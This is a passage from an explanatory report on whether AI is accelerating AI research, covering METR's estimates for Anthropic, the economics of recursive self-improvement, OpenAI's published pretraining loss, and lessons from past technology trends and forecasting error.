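METR roughly estimates that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff said that AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely did research by itself, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

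The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. Ruling out faster compute growth makes a large contribution from AI more likely, but other causes, such as good ideas from people, are still possible. METR had further evidence on this question, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had similar doubts about a staff survey, including its sample size and how it framed its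 questions.

METR's own research is another reason for distrust. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 experiment in which METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI, they took 19% longer but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The models of 2026 are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment still shows how badly people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

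Counts of code avoid this problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase still implies that AI at least doubled individual researchers' productivity.

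Research also depends on computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up less than researchers do. Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, and cited Anthropic's view that a fourfold increase in productivity would less than double the pace. Both estimates are guesses, but they fit a rule in which the pace of progress rises with productivity to the power 0.39. By that rule, a 12-fold increase in productivity would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is more than METR found. A fourfold increase would produce the 1.7-fold speedup that METR's estimate attributes to AI. If the rule holds, AI could therefore explain most of the acceleration even if staff are overestimating its effect on their productivity threefold.

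### When the feedback loop grows and when it fades

Better models can speed up AI research, and faster research produces better models. This loop can keep accelerating progress, or its effects can shrink with each cycle. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note from July, that the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is.

The note introduces a longer paper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define *A* as the efficiency of training methods. If *A* doubles, a model of the same ability needs half as much training compute. The growth of *A* depends on three numbers:

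*e* = *a* + *bc*.

Here *a* is the percentage change in the speed of discovery when existing methods are 1% better. It is usually below 1, because the easiest improvements come first. Models improve by *c* percent when methods are 1% better, and discovery speeds up by *b* percent when models are 1% better. The product *bc* is therefore the percentage by which 1% better methods speed up discovery through better models. If *e* is above 1, the growth rate of *A* keeps rising even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If *e* is below 1, the growth rate falls unless researchers or compute are added.

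The table shows one case on each side, both starting from a doubling time of 12 months. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*e*) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of *A* | Time needed if *e* = 0.8 | Time needed if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 15.8 months | 9.1 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |

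If *e* stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would shrink so fast that *A* would become infinite in less than eight years. No real process can do that, so *e* would have to fall at some point.

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated the loop's strength, using the ECI to measure ability. They assume, based on past data, that 1% more research effort eventually makes methods 1% more efficient, and that this adds 0.065 points to the index. A one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce another one-point gain. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

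Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true effect was probably smaller.

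At 9%, a one-point gain leads to successively smaller gains of 0.59, 0.34 and 0.20 points, and the total never exceeds 2.4 points. At 20%, the subsequent gains grow from 1.3 points to 1.7 and then 2.2, so the total has no limit.

A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. In these equations, if staff and compute grow at constant rates, a loop with an effect of 9% a point eventually makes ability rise 2.4 times as fast as it would with no feedback, and the pace then stays at that level. This is about the size of the slope break METR found at Anthropic, so a doubled pace does not mean that the loop has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that progress can be fast without reinforcing itself. It also concludes that self-reinforcement can begin before any acceleration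 is visible.

The loop may have become stronger since that estimate. Anthropic staff reported that their productivity gains had doubled within a few months, and the doubling could be real if they exaggerate by the same factor each time. By the rule based on Todd's figures, doubling productivity speeds up research by about 30%. This would meet the 15% threshold only if the newer model were less than two points better than the older one, and even at 15 points a year, models gain two points in under two months. The loop was therefore probably still below the threshold, but the evidence is weak, and this could easily be wrong.

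Even a loop above the threshold could produce only a burst. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, and further improvements can raise that saving to at most 50%. Other methods have a fixed limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Some new methods also work well only in very large training runs, so researchers would need more compute to benefit from them.

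Whitfill and Cunningham do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. METR saw no limit on methods, data or compute at Anthropic that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detail.

### Reasons the estimate could be wrong

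METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than its pace in that period, the speed-up is about 1.5 times instead of 1.9. Similarly, the slow year after GPT-4 makes later progress on the ECI look faster.

The index also concentrates on tasks that a computer or another model can grade, so Anthropic may have improved less on work that is harder to define. This makes the result less informative about most jobs, but not necessarily about the feedback loop, because much of AI research consists of measurable problems, such as making a training run faster. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could become much better at these problems while its other abilities improve at the old rate. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term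 than a broad one.

METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, more automation could speed up research again, and Anthropic's index has sometimes risen more slowly than its models' real-world effects. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that a public risk report from Anthropic in August understated the acceleration at the time.

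McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. McCandlish also promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, but it had not done so by early December.

### Discoveries outside benchmarks

Faster research should eventually lead to more discoveries. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for changes in trend in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warn that some mistakes probably remain.

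The clearest change was in security, where the number of reported vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit, rose sharply.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

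AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AI's role in Microsoft's reports is less clear, because only 1.3% of them mention it. People also spent far more money looking for flaws in 2026. The more serious categories of flaws generally grew more slowly. According to the security company VulnCheck, reported flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%.

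Mathematics probably sped up too, but good baselines are scarce. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the increase is little evidence of the papers' value. Cunningham and Rush also checked several well-known lists of open problems and found that AI had helped solve two problems and half of a third in 2026. They call this weak evidence of acceleration.

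Algorithm design is the field closest to AI research, and it showed no clear acceleration. One of the seven series Cunningham and Rush examined comes from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small part of that reduction. In a contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not exceptional for that contest. The chess engine Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware against a fixed opponent, has kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year.

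Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because AI systems had already set new records on several individual optimisation problems. They suggest that people may have spent less on AI in this field, that the problems may suit AI less well, or that companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. Secrecy could explain why the public record is flat despite METR's later findings at Anthropic, since the company redacted its evidence to avoid helping competitors. It also means outsiders cannot yet use public discoveries to confirm that AI is speeding up AI research.

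## OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, a figure that AI companies normally keep secret. The loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. But nearly all of the earlier fall came in the first year, and the recent rate is only about twice that year's.

### What pretraining loss measures

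To measure a language model's loss after pretraining, its first stage of training, researchers run it on text kept out of its training data and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*.

Suppose a line of code reads "return total / count", and each of its four parts is one token.

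| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| return | 50% | 0.69 |
| total | 25% | 1.39 |
| / | 40% | 0.92 |
| count | 80% | 0.22 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 2.24. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.24 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

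Small changes in the loss add up over a long text. If the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.76, the probability the model assigns to a 100-token passage rises about a millionfold.

OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that improvements in this loss underlie most new abilities. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could reason usefully in writing, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki also writes that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses.

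### The published points

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview) | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn 2026 | about 0.76 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | about 0.73 |

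The figures from GPT-4o to o3 are the ones Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, used in a reply to OpenAI, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The values for GPT-5.2 and the unreleased model are rougher.

Several points in the flat stretch are nearly equal because they measure nearly the same base model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. GPT-4.5 was the exception. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

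OpenAI had practical reasons to wait. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the company had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the size that earlier GPT releases suggested for GPT-5, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, or around half of the company's chips, for three months.

### METR's estimate and the scaling laws

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR note by Cotra and Denain (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's points, with a break in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. Including it would make the recent fall look steeper, since the loss fell by about 0.17 between GPT-5.2 and that model, or 0.18 a year.

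Cotra and Denain point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls predictably with model size, data and compute, following a power law. With a floor included, the relation for compute is

*L* = *E* + *kC*^(−α).

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, and *k* and α are constants. *E* is the floor, the loss that no model can remove because text is not perfectly predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by the same fraction. If compute grows by the same factor each year, the loss falls by less each year. For example, if the loss starts 0.40 above the floor and that gap shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.040, then 0.036, then 0.032.

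A faster fall requires faster growth in compute, better methods, or both. Better methods can make a big difference. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4 from the year before.

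### How the baseline changes the result

The next table compares METR's rate for 2026, 0.156 a year, with three baselines taken from the published points.

| Baseline | Change in loss | Fall a year | 2026 rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 to December 2025 | 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.024 | 6.5 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.080 | 2.0 |
| March 2023 to December 2025 | 0.91 to 0.90 | 0.0036 | 43 |

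The first row is close to METR's result. It differs slightly because METR fitted a line to all the models, while the table uses only the first and last. A single line through this period averages one year of rapid improvement with almost three years of very little, so it describes neither well.

The figure of 43 is almost meaningless because the two losses are rounded. The true fall over the flat stretch could be anything from zero to 0.02, so the multiple could be any number from 21 up. The figure also leaves out GPT-4.5. If we count the best base model to date, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.876 over the same period, and the multiple is about 13.

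The figure of 2.0 could easily change too, because it depends on two models and their release dates. GPT-3.5 was also the basis of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. If we use that date for GPT-3.5, the loss fell by 0.08 in three and a half months, or about 0.27 a year. The 2026 rate would then be slower than the rate before GPT-4.

All three baselines show that the loss is falling much faster than it did in 2024 and 2025, but not that the rate is unprecedented.

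### Whether OpenAI is catching up

If the loss had kept falling by 8% a year after GPT-4, the rate of the year before, it would have reached 0.67 by November 2026, compared with about 0.73 for the unreleased model. If there is a floor that the loss cannot go below, the expected falls shrink faster. With a floor of 0.6, a steady scaling law through the first two points gives 0.73 for November 2026, which matches the unreleased model. The floor is unknown, so the exact match is a coincidence, but a steady trend with a long interruption can fit both ends of the series.

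gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a history of this kind. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The break in METR's chart falls at about the same time. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements by human researchers, and used computing power it had accumulated in the meantime to train a few progressively larger models. In gw's view this is the "null hypothesis to beat", and METR should have included it.

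OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. It also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Most of the fall in loss so far is therefore weak evidence for the feedback loop that METR investigated at Anthropic. Pachocki thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

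The catch-up explanation fits Anthropic's data less well. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss also fell sharply with an unreleased model from November 2026, and SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic gained significantly from larger pretraining runs while OpenAI was stuck. But Anthropic's loss had also been flat for a time. Kaplan found almost no difference in loss between Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet.

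If OpenAI is catching up, the steep fall is a burst and should slow once the company has used up its backlog of research and computing power. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Starting from 0.73 in November 2026, the loss would reach 0.70 by about the end of January 2027 at METR's rate, or in April at the 2022 rate of 0.08 a year. A few months' difference in the timing of one model could easily be chance, so it will probably take several more models to tell whether the rate has fallen.

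### Possible faults in the measurement

Toby Ord has raised the concern that the chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared a tokenizer, but from GPT-4o onwards OpenAI used one with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens. Each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

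If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new units. The fall over the flat stretch would then be about 0.06 instead of 0.01, and the 2026 rate would be about 7 times the rate of that period instead of 43 times. It would be about 4 times the rate for the whole period from 2022 to 2025. The tokenizer change could therefore exaggerate the acceleration by hiding earlier progress, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

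The test text is another possible source of error. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data, but chance differences between texts matter less when every model predicts the same code than they would if each model had a different test. A systematic difference would be more serious. If OpenAI trained later models on more code, or on more code in the style of its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on other text. OpenAI says it chose its codebase because it relies most on measurements of loss on that code, but accepts that the choice of text can make the comparison misleading. For example, because of their training data, GPT-2 and GPT-3's loss on code is a poor guide to their general ability.

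With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's model also uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. Microsoft's loss is far below 0.90, which makes it less likely that the low scores come from a peculiarity of OpenAI's training, but one model's result cannot confirm how fast the loss fell.

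In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, warns that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. He suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows that Anthropic's loss also falls over time, so a fault specific to OpenAI's test could not explain the progress at both companies.

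The unknown floor has the opposite effect from the tokenizer and may make the acceleration look too small. If the floor is zero, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removed 8% of the loss that better models could remove, and the fall from 0.90 to 0.73 removed 19%. If the floor is 0.6, they removed 21% and 57%. Near the floor, the loss will level off even if models continue to improve. OpenAI expects that smaller falls in loss will then bring larger gains in intelligence.

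### Why benchmark scores rose while the loss was flat

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from reasoning models, and writing out a chain of reasoning does not improve the base model's predictions. IT之家 reports that GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, although their losses were within 0.002 of one another. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

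OpenAI's acceleration therefore starts at different times on the two measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that the faster progress on the ECI from 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. If so, OpenAI's benchmark progress sped up while its pretraining loss was hardly changing.

In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall several times faster, but OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at about 15 points a year. It rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and then to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

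One possible explanation is that the gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking and better base models made up the difference. If so, the end of the catch-up in pretraining could also slow benchmark progress. Another is that the index does not capture everything that better base models can do, such as solving open problems in mathematics. The published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but the sevenfold change in loss has come with a much smaller change in the pace of benchmark progress.

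## Other technologies that sped up, and how far a short record can be projected

The fastest AI trends began in 2024 or later, so forecasters have less than three years of data on them. Aircraft, processors, genome sequencing and solar panels have longer histories, which show what can follow a period of fast progress.

| Measure | Period | Change a year | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record | 1955–1965 | 10% faster | 6% in total by 1976, nothing since |
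| Processor clock rate | 1978–2004 | 29% faster | About 2.5% a year to 2024 |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2007–2011 | 82% cheaper | 22% cheaper a year to 2022 |
| Price of a transistor | 38 years of data | 39% cheaper | No end within the data |
| Price of solar panels | 1980–2013 | 10% cheaper | Further falls |

### Aircraft speed

The first official air speed record, from 1906, was 26 miles an hour. By August 1955 the record was 822, an average rise of 7% a year. In March 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, flew at 1,132 miles an hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* counts this jump as 19 years of progress at the previous rate. It also finds that the record rose by 16 miles an hour a year before the Delta 2 and by 129 a year from then until 1965. Growth also sped up in percentage terms.

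In 1965 the air speed record reached 2,070 miles an hour. If it had risen by 129 miles an hour each year after that, it would have passed 3,500 by 1976. That year an American SR-71 flew at 2,193, and no crewed jet has officially flown faster since. Rocket planes launched from larger aircraft have flown faster, but their record of 4,519 dates from 1967.

Some people at the time expected speeds to rise without limit. *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (2011), an online copy of an essay by the engineer G. Harry Stine from about 1961, describes a speed curve that members of the US Air Force's research office had drawn. By Stine's account, aeroplane speeds were already levelling off, but rockets were taking over, and the combined curve kept getting steeper. A post titled *STINE* quotes the resulting forecast that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982".

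Stine's method allowed for each technology to reach a limit, but assumed that a faster one would always replace it. That assumption held for a few more years. People reached orbit in 1961 and flew to the Moon in 1968, but no faster kind of vehicle followed. The S-curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons also depend on new technologies replacing those that reach their limits.

Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes how Boeing's best engineers in 1965 were designing an airliner to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, while the company regarded the 747 as a stopgap. But faster aircraft needed exotic materials and far more fuel, sonic booms disturbed people on the ground, and few passengers would pay to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. Today's airliners fly slightly slower than the Boeing 707 of the 1950s.

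Some of these problems were visible in advance. The Air Force spent six months flying supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City to find out whether the noise bothered people. The problems did not show up in the speed record, which measured what engineers could build rather than what anyone would pay for. The technology worked, since Concorde flew passengers at supersonic speed for about 25 years.

### Processor clock rates

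A processor's clock rate is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 million cycles a second (5 MHz) in 1978, and the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz) in late 2004. Clock rates grew 29% a year over those 26 years. At that pace, desktop processors would have reached about 580 GHz by late 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 GHz.

Heat stopped the trend toward faster clocks. A chip's power use rises with its clock rate and with the square of its voltage. Smaller transistors had let designers lower the voltage with each generation, which offset the extra power used by faster clocks. By the early 2000s, designers could not lower the voltage much further, because very small transistors leak current even when they are switched off.

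The physics was familiar, but Intel was slow to act on it. Idle Words recounts that the company was working on a 7 GHz chip, which gave off 150 watts, before it switched around 2005 to putting several processors, or cores, on each chip.

Computers kept getting faster after clock rates stopped rising, but software had to divide its work among many cores to benefit. This is difficult for many programs but easy for neural networks. A forecaster who correctly predicted that clock rates would level off, but treated them as a measure of all computing, would have underestimated what computers could do.

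### The cost of sequencing a genome

*The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, tracks what the centres of the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) have spent to sequence one human genome. The cost fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, or 35% a year. Over the next four years it fell to $7,743, or 82% a year. From then until May 2022 it fell to $562, or 22% a year.

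The fast fall ended abruptly. The cost dropped by 73% in the year to October 2011 and by 15% in the following year. The next table projects the cost from October 2011 at the rates of the two earlier periods.

| Date | Actual cost | Projection at the 2007–2011 rate | Projection at the 2001–2007 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | $6,618 | $1,400 | $5,100 |
| October 2013 | $5,096 | $255 | $3,300 |
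| November 2017 | $1,015 | $0.24 | $580 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $0.0001 | $85 |

After the burst, the cost of sequencing a genome fell even more slowly than the earlier rate of 35% a year. The speed-up was temporary, but its gains lasted. If the cost had kept falling at that earlier rate from 2007, without the burst, a genome would have cost about $14,000 in May 2022, or 25 times the actual figure.

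According to NHGRI, the fast fall began in January 2008, when its centres replaced the older Sanger method with second-generation machines. The definition of the cost changed at the same time, and figures since then assume that researchers already have a reference genome. A genome without a reference would need more sequencing, so its cost fell less, but the change in definition can hardly account for much of a 900-fold fall.

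The cause of this speed-up was visible years ahead. From 2004, NHGRI awarded grants for new sequencing machines, with a goal of cutting the cost of sequencing a genome 100-fold to $100,000 in five years. The cost was $108,065 in July 2009 and $70,333 three months later. The grants' longer-term goal was $1,000, and the cost first fell below that in November 2019, according to the agency's figures. A forecaster who knew about the grants could have expected a large fall, but could not have told from the cost figures up to October 2011 that the fall was about to end.

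### Transistors and solar panels

Some fast trends have lasted for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* Transistor prices fell by 39% a year on average over 38 years. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 to 2013 its price fell by about 10% a year, though it departed from this trend for several years in the early 2000s.

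The transistor trend depended on a long series of improvements rather than one replacement. Making transistors smaller also made them faster and cheaper, so sales of each generation helped pay for the next. In the 2014 talk, Cegłowski argued that this was ending because most people's devices were already good enough. He said the industry was turning away from very high performance for lack of demand, which AI later created.

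Solar panels are a manufactured product, which companies can keep learning to make more cheaply. Coal power is different because much of its cost is fuel, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Nuclear power became two or three times more expensive over the period that Farmer and Lafond examined. For several decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were only about a third of the actual cost.

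Sceptics doubted that solar power could expand fast enough to matter. One optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had it supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar power kept growing as it had, it would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. Its share is still far below that, so extrapolating its use failed even though its price kept falling.

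A natural explanation for falling prices is that manufacturers cut costs as they gain experience making a product. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts based on cumulative production, a measure of that experience, are only slightly better than forecasts based on time. The two methods usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount. Knowing a plausible cause of a trend therefore improves a forecast only a little, at least when the cause has itself been growing steadily.

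### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the error in such a projection should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift,

*yₛ* = *yₛ*₋₁ + μ + *nₛ*.

Here *yₛ* is the logarithm of the cost in year *s*, μ is the drift, or average change per year, and *nₛ* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a discovery makes this year's drop in cost unusually large, next year's cost starts from the lower level.

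A forecaster with *m* yearly changes estimates the drift by their average. The changes in between cancel out, so this is just the total change divided by *m*. Extending the estimate *t* years ahead gives an error with variance

*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

The term *t* comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance *K*², so the variances add up. This part of the error remains even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

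The term *t*²/*m* comes from estimating the drift. An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. The same error recurs in every year of the forecast, so after *t* years the total error is *t* times as large and its variance is *t*² times as large. The two terms are equal when *t* = *m*. When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated trend therefore adds more uncertainty than future surprises do.

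The table shows this for a projection five years ahead. Its last two columns give the 95% range as a factor above or below the forecast. One column uses the noise in transistor prices (*K* = 0.24) and the other uses the noise in sequencing costs (*K* = 0.83). Both assume that the forecaster knows *K*.

| Years of data | *t* | *t*²/*m* | Sum | Standard deviation | Factor, transistors | Factor, sequencing |
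|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 4.2*K* | 7.1 | 900 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2*K* | 4.4 | 170 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 2.6*K* | 3.4 | 67 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.2*K* | 2.9 | 38 |

With two years of data, 71% of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. With 15 years, that share is 25%.

More frequent observations don't improve the estimate of the drift much, because in the model it depends only on the first and last points and the time between them. Data on thirty AI models released over two years give no more precise an estimate of the yearly rate than data on three would, except that the larger sample averages out measurement errors.

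In practice the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). The error doubles with five years of data and rises by 17% with 15. The formula works only for *m* above 3. Two yearly changes are too few to show how noisy the trend is, because the estimate of *K* can come out so close to zero by chance that the average squared error, measured in units of that estimate, is infinite.

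### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each past year, using only the data available at that point, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes.

The errors grew with the forecast's length much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to good and bad years coming in runs. When they let part of each year's shock carry over into the next, with a strength of 0.63 for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones. But they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors, and a more direct estimate from the data gave only 0.25. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

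Forecast errors kept shrinking as the number of yearly changes used to make them rose from 4 to 16, the most that a reasonable number of the technologies could supply. If old data had usually been misleading, errors would have started to grow at some point. On average, then, discarding the early part of a record made forecasts worse.

These results may be too favourable for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies because the full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out, and a technology that stopped improving early would be more likely to be excluded. Second, most of the remaining 53 are industrial chemicals, whose costs typically fell by less than 10% a year.

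Noise was greater in faster-moving technologies. The fastest was genome sequencing, with an average drift of 0.84 a year on the logarithmic scale. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 2.1 a year on that scale, two and a half times as fast. No technology in the data moved nearly as fast as AI has recently, so the noise in sequencing costs may understate the noise in AI progress.

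### When the trend itself breaks

The formula assumes that the drift is constant and that only its estimate is uncertain. If the drift changes by Δ just after the forecast, the error grows by a further *t*Δ. The square of this added term, *t*²Δ², does not depend on *m*, so a longer record does not reduce it.

Suppose a five-year forecast of transistor prices, based on 15 years of data, had predicted a 12-fold fall, but prices stopped falling the day it was made. Even allowing for runs of good and bad years, the formula gives only about a one in a thousand chance that the price five years later would be at least as high as on that day. Yet clock rates nearly stopped rising as suddenly after 26 years of growth, and aircraft records stopped after 70. Two cases among a few famous technologies are too few to show how often trends stop, but they suggest that one in a thousand is far too low.

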